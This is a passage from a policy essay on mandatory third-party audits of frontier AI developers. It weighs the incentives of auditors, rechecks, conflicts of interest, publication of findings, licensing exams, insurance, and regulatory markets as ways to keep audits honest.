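The levy budget pays a public body to recheck two of the ten audits each year. Under the earlier assumptions, an assigned auditor that tests properly and reports a fault gives up $2.5 million, of which $2 million is the cost of the tests. If it skips the tests and signs a false report, exposure would cost it $40 million. Honest testing is therefore the more profitable choice if the chance of exposure is above 6.25%. If 1% of false reports come to light without a recheck, the public body needs to catch slightly more than a quarter of the false reports it rechecks to exceed that threshold.

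Governments struggle to hire AI specialists, which is the main argument for using private auditors. But two rechecks a year need far fewer people than ten full audits. A government that could not staff two rechecks would also be unable to judge the quality of its private auditors.

Larger penalties for false reports would raise the $40 million. They would also raise insurance costs, which a large accounting firm can bear more easily than a start-up. After a disaster, a court may struggle to tell a careless auditor from an unlucky one. Auditors who fear this will fill their reports with so many qualifications that nobody can use them.

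A legislature can reduce the problem by punishing auditors for false statements about their work. An auditor that claims to have asked 500 dangerous questions but asked only 50 should pay a heavy fine. It should not be fined if it asked all 500, described them accurately and missed a danger that one more question would have revealed. Tying the fine to the size of the audit firm would avoid driving out small competitors, although a very small firm would then need insurance or a bond to have enough at stake.

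### Separating advice from audit

An auditor that helped Larkspur design its filters has a reason to find that the filters work. A ban on selling both advice and audits to the same client removes that conflict. It also removes the consulting income an auditor could lose by reporting a fault.

If only five firms were qualified to audit Larkspur, however, it could use the ban to disqualify the three strictest by hiring them as advisers. A complete ban might also push good specialists out of auditing if advice pays better. The rule could limit how many approved auditors a developer may hire for advice, and require an auditor to wait a year before checking a client it has advised. These limits would make some advice harder to buy while skilled people are scarce, so a developer might fix its faults more slowly.

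### Publishing what auditors find

Illinois requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the audit, which they will presumably write themselves. Anthropic's framework would have the evaluator publish its own review of the developer's risk report. The evaluator would say whether it found the analysis rigorous, whether it disagreed with the developer's risk estimate, and whether the developer had redacted anything important. It would have to protect confidential information, but could otherwise publish its concerns, including any about the developer's conduct during the review.

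Publishing audit reports lets researchers compare auditors and notice if one never finds anything. But an engineer who would privately tell an auditor about a weak test may say nothing if she expects her words to become public, and a description of an unrepaired fault could help an attacker. Publishing the conclusion, the scope and any refusal of access immediately, but withholding technical details until the developer has had time to fix the fault, would avoid most of the harm to security. It would do little to keep engineers frank, so their conversations with auditors would need separate protection.

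### Opening the market

An open standard is one that anyone can read and use without joining an association or paying its owner. Entry by examination means that anyone who can do the work may sell it. For example, a public body could give candidates a model with several dangerous behaviours hidden in it and count how many they find. Model testers would not need an accounting licence to pass, but accountants who had never attacked a model would have to learn how.

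Established auditors will volunteer to write the exam, and they might make it test whatever they already do well. Methods also change quickly, and candidates will share the answers, so the examiners would need to build new models regularly. The $1.5 million in the levy budget might not be enough for that. An exam that tests only a few essential skills would be cheaper to maintain than a general licence and would exclude fewer people, but it would let through some auditors with serious gaps in their knowledge.

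### Disclosure and expiry

Legislators should ask anyone who advises on a mandate to disclose what share of their income comes from work the mandate would require, who funds them and which clauses they proposed. Disclosure would take almost no effort. It would answer the question about Fathom that the SB 813 records left open, and an investigator could compare the proposed clauses with the final law. A full disclosure from Desai, for example, would have mentioned her firm's link to AIUC.

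Disclosure can mislead as well. A legislator may dismiss a good proposal because Fieldfare would profit from it and accept a bad one from a professor with no financial interest. Larger vendors can also lobby through trade associations, so the disclosure rule would have to cover the associations' main funders.

An expiry date puts the burden of proof on the people who want to keep the mandate. Without one, a mandate for useless audits can survive for decades because the companies selling them care much more about it than anyone else does. But when disasters are rare, a few years without one are weak evidence that the audits work. Suppose the chance of a disaster each year is 2% without audits and 1% with them. The chance of five years without a disaster is then about 90% without audits and 95% with them, so a legislature could not tell from five such years whether the audits had halved the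 risk.

The legislature would have to judge the mandate by countable results, such as how many serious faults auditors found, how many of them developers fixed and how often back-checks agreed with the original report, and it should choose these measures at the start. An expiry date also gives developers a scheduled chance to block the renewal of a law that works, and may discourage people from training as auditors because the job could disappear. Letting the list of approved auditors and required tests expire, while keeping the basic duty, would reduce both risks, but the basic duty would then remain even if it proved useless.

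Few of these repairs work well alone. In a companion to its survey of proposals, the Center for Democracy and Technology lists eight factors it describes as required for effective outside assessment. A bill may therefore improve little if it adopts only the most popular repair.

### Government testing, insurance and private regulators

A legislature could rely on public testers, who have no fees to lose, instead of repairing private auditing. AFP reported that a group of more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, asked on 21 September for compulsory tests and outside reviews of the most capable models. The United States, Britain, China, Russia and France did not sign.

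Public testers can come under other kinds of pressure. They may hope for jobs at the companies they test, and their ministers may want those companies to invest. Such pressure is hard to detect when tests are secret, because outsiders cannot tell how strict they are. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, but had not published it when advocates wrote to President Trump on 9 September. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

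A second alternative is to make developers pay for the harm their models cause and require them to insure against it. Larkspur's insurer would want an honest audit and could raise Larkspur's premium after a bad result. The hospital whose records were stolen could sue the developer.

This works best for losses that are common enough to price and small enough to pay. If Larkspur is worth $10 billion and carries $1 billion of insurance, other people would bear at least 97.8% of the loss from a $500 billion disaster. Developers can also capture a liability system by lobbying for caps on damages or for a defence like the one in the first draft of SB 813. Insurers would gain from a law that made their cover compulsory, and would gain more from one that named their own standard as the way to qualify for it.

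The third alternative gave rise to the IVO. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and that companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves. They propose a market in regulation, which would work in four steps:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk.
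2. It licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve those outcomes.
3. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but may choose which one.
4. The government checks the results and can withdraw the licence of a regulator that fails.

Unlike auditors, Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would design the rules as well as check compliance. They would compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the government's goals. This could be an advantage for AI, where a detailed rule may be out of date within months.

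The other steps are safe only if the fourth works. Chile's vehicle inspectors also competed, and drivers favored the lenient ones. If the government can measure the outcome, it can remove a lenient regulator before too many customers choose that regulator. For a rare disaster, the government may have nothing to measure until the disaster happens, and until then Larkspur can choose whichever regulator requires the least. American IVO proposals have adopted the private licensed checker more readily than the measurable public goal that would keep the checker honest.

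These alternatives can also support one another. Public testers could do the back-checks on private auditors, and insurers could cover ordinary losses while the government sets limits for catastrophic ones. A developer would then have to win over several bodies with different interests, but those bodies could blame one another when something went wrong.

### Whether to start with an imperfect mandate

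An audit mandate creates customers for auditors, who now have too few, and so encourages more people to enter the field. This can ease the shortage of competent auditors that opponents of mandates often point out. If Illinois requires audits in 2028, universities and firms have a reason to start training people now, and the first audits will show which tests are useful. New suppliers entered the non-profit audit market after Sarbanes-Oxley, which suggests that a shortage can shrink within a few years.

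Anthropic made a similar argument in 2024, when it thought the right standards were not yet obvious and the best way to find them was to build a trial version of the system and study the results. By June 2026 it wanted binding rules. In an essay that month, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and called for compulsory third-party tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. He also wanted government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Waiting for a mature profession could mean several generations of such models with no compulsory checks.

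The case against starting early is that a bad mandate creates people who will defend it. The five auditors on a closed list have no rent to protect until the law passes and they begin sharing $10 million a year, or $100 million over ten years. A $5 million campaign is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of keeping the list by more than five percentage points. The defenders will also have some fair arguments, as the Cyber AB did when it asked the Pentagon to preserve the value of certificates that contractors had already bought. The credit-rating agencies kept their official status for more than thirty years before the financial crisis.

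However, vendors will oppose only some changes to an imperfect law. They would gladly accept more tests, more frequent audits or a wider range of customers, so a legislature can add these later with their help. Open entry, assigned auditors, back-checks, penalties or a ban on selling advice will be much harder to add, since each would take something away from firms already in the market. A legislature that wants to start early should therefore include these rules in the first version of the law, even if it begins with only a few simple tests.

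Illinois has done roughly the reverse, creating customers for auditors but leaving most of the rules for auditors until later. It has more than a year to repair the law before the first audits. Few firms have built a business on the law yet, so a repair would face fewer opponents now than in 2030.
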